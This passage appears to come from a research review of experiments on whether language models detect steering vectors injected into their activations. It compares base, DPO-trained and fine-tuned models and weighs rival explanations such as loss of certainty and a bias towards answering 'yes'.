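Gemma's base model, which has had no training as an assistant, can't detect injected vectors. It reported an injection on about 40% of trials with a vector and on 42.3% of trials without one. The strongest gate's pattern was also much weaker in the base model, so the gating mechanism seems to develop largely after pre-training.

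The researchers looked for the training stage that produces this ability in OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage. After training on example answers, the model still reported injections more often when there were none than when there were some. False reports fell to almost zero only after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. When the researchers repeated the DPO stage, the model's detection rate was 14.4 percentage points above its false-positive rate. When they trained it on only the better answers from the same kind of data, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false-positive rate.

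One reading is that preference training gives the model a firm default answer of "no", which the base model lacks, and that an injection can disrupt this default. This would explain why the false-positive rate falls so far without requiring that the model learned to recognise injections.

Other changes can make reports much more common. Removing the direction responsible for refusals from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3%. A constant vector trained on 400 concepts raised detection by 74.7 points on 100 new ones without adding false positives. With this vector, the strongest gate became less important and features in later layers contributed more, so the gates are not the only route to a correct report.

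### Models trained to detect injections

Fine-tuning can also make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models on examples with and without injected vectors. After training, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, up from 7.9%, with no false positives.

The rotation towards a shared direction in the Gemma 2 9B model, described earlier, is gradual. For 18 new concepts, the average cosine similarity with that direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at layer 41, with no sudden jump at any layer. The predicted change that worked as well as full steering came from a single formula, Av + b, where v is the original vector and A and b are a fixed matrix and vector. On new concepts, its predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the real changes, compared with 0.44 for simply rescaling v.

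Ablating attention heads barely reduced detection, so here too the process seems to be spread over many components. But unlike Gemma 3's process, a roughly linear map to a shared direction doesn't explain how opposite vectors could both trigger detection, which needs something like the gates.

The fine-tuned model also doesn't detect edits in general. It ignored 94% of random vectors of the same length, although its training had included such vectors, and it missed almost all concept vectors made by methods that gave quite different directions from those in training. Before fine-tuning, the model transforms injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, but the resulting direction doesn't trigger detection in the fine-tuned model. Training therefore seems to have redirected an existing process so that it produces a report, which makes fine-tuned models weak evidence about what an ordinary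 model does.

### Does an injection only make answers less certain?

Sridharan tested the main rival explanation on 14 open models, injecting 50 concepts at seven depths and five strengths. Sridharan measured how far each injection moved the logit difference between "yes" and "no" for the detection question and for factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

On average, injection moved answers to the detection question only 0.013 logits further towards "yes" than answers to the factual questions, with an uncertainty range from −0.138 to 0.163. But the difference varied widely between models, from 4.14 in a small Qwen model to −2.83 in a larger one. The average also covers injections from 14% to 100% of the way through each model, so it could obscure a mechanism that works only at certain depths.

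The starting logit difference predicted the shifts better. Injections tended to move large differences towards zero, whether the model preferred "yes" or "no". If a difference of −6 shrinks to −2, the chance of "yes" rises from 0.2% to 12%, and the chance of "no" rises by the same amount if a difference of +6 shrinks to +2. A general push towards "yes" would raise both differences.

To distinguish between these explanations, Sridharan reversed the questions, asking whether this was a control trial and whether the Earth is round. Several models moved towards "no" on the factual questions, which fits a loss of certainty but not a push towards "yes". But the results were mixed. Qwen-14B, for example, became more likely to call an injected trial a control trial, which neither a loss of certainty nor real detection would predict.

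In another test, Sridharan asked whether the model detected a thought about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one, such as masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between the two cases. This is good evidence that whether a model said "yes" didn't depend on which concept was injected, but a model could still detect that something was wrong without identifying it. The Gemma circuit works roughly like this, with different concepts activating different carriers that suppress the same gates.

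Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reach a similar conclusion from Qwen and Llama models, which often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. They also tested whether a model might infer the injection from the prompt. A "bread" vector makes the model expect text about bread, so an ordinary prompt about interpretability research becomes more surprising, and the model could answer "yes" on that basis. They found that this may explain some of the behaviour, but not all.

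The gates and the loss of certainty may be two descriptions of the same effect. Sridharan measured a confident "no" becoming less confident, and the Gemma study found features that support "no" and become less active under injection. If injection weakens "no" in the same way on questions that have nothing to do with injections, the gates are part of a general response to disturbance. If it does so mainly on the detection question, the case for a specific mechanism is much stronger.

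The evidence that models detect injected concepts varies between models. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, a shift towards "yes" on any question fully explains the apparent detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a similar finding by Victor Godet in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model, where the shift was about as large for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injection. But Godet later found that the model could detect injections better than chance in a task without yes-or-no answers. Lederman and Mahowald's controls also separated layers where injection produces a general bias towards "yes" from layers where the effect depends on whether the question is about injection.

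### Removing the vector before asking

Many of these experiments leave the vector in place while the model answers, so the vector can directly affect both the "yes" and the concept the model names. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) avoided this by steering Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first part of a conversation and turning the steering off before the model read the question. The injection could then affect the answer only through the keys and values saved for earlier tokens, which later tokens read through attention.

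By default, the model reported an injection only 0.3% of the time. Adding accurate information about how introspection might work in a transformer raised the rate to 39.9%. Even when the model answered "no", the logit lens showed a detection signal in the middle layers that weakened near the output. The low default rate may therefore be due more to suppression in the last layers than to a lack of information.

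A response to Sridharan's post from the *Latent Introspection* side argues that leaving steering on adds noise to the logits and makes it impossible to tell whether the model identified the concept or was pushed to name it. The second point is hard to dispute. If the model names the concept correctly after steering is turned off, then information about the concept survived in the saved activations and attention carried it forward. But the saved activations could also carry a general disturbance, so a "yes" alone is ambiguous. Even correct naming doesn't require the model to represent the concept as injected, since it may be repeating a concept that was strongly present earlier.

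### The case after a year of replications

In *LLM Introspection*, a review published on 4 December 2026, Shiller repeated several existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that these explanations can account for much of the apparent ability in open models. Shiller also examines how much a model's trained tendency to deny having mental states affects its answers. The effect could be large, since detection rose sharply in Gemma when the refusal direction was removed.

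Shiller's conclusion depends partly on the assumption that current training is unlikely to produce introspection. On that assumption, an ordinary side effect of steering is the better explanation whenever it predicts the same answers as introspection would. This reasoning seems reasonable for a "yes" given while the vector is active. It is less convincing for experiments that remove the vector before the model answers, or for layers where the effect depends on the question.

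None of this settles what happened in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Shiller argues that, because open models can show similar behaviour for other reasons, researchers with access to the leading companies' models must now show that those models are different. Anthropic could start by looking for gates in Claude, resetting them, and comparing the effect on the detection question with the effect on unrelated questions that Claude normally answers "no" with about the same confidence.
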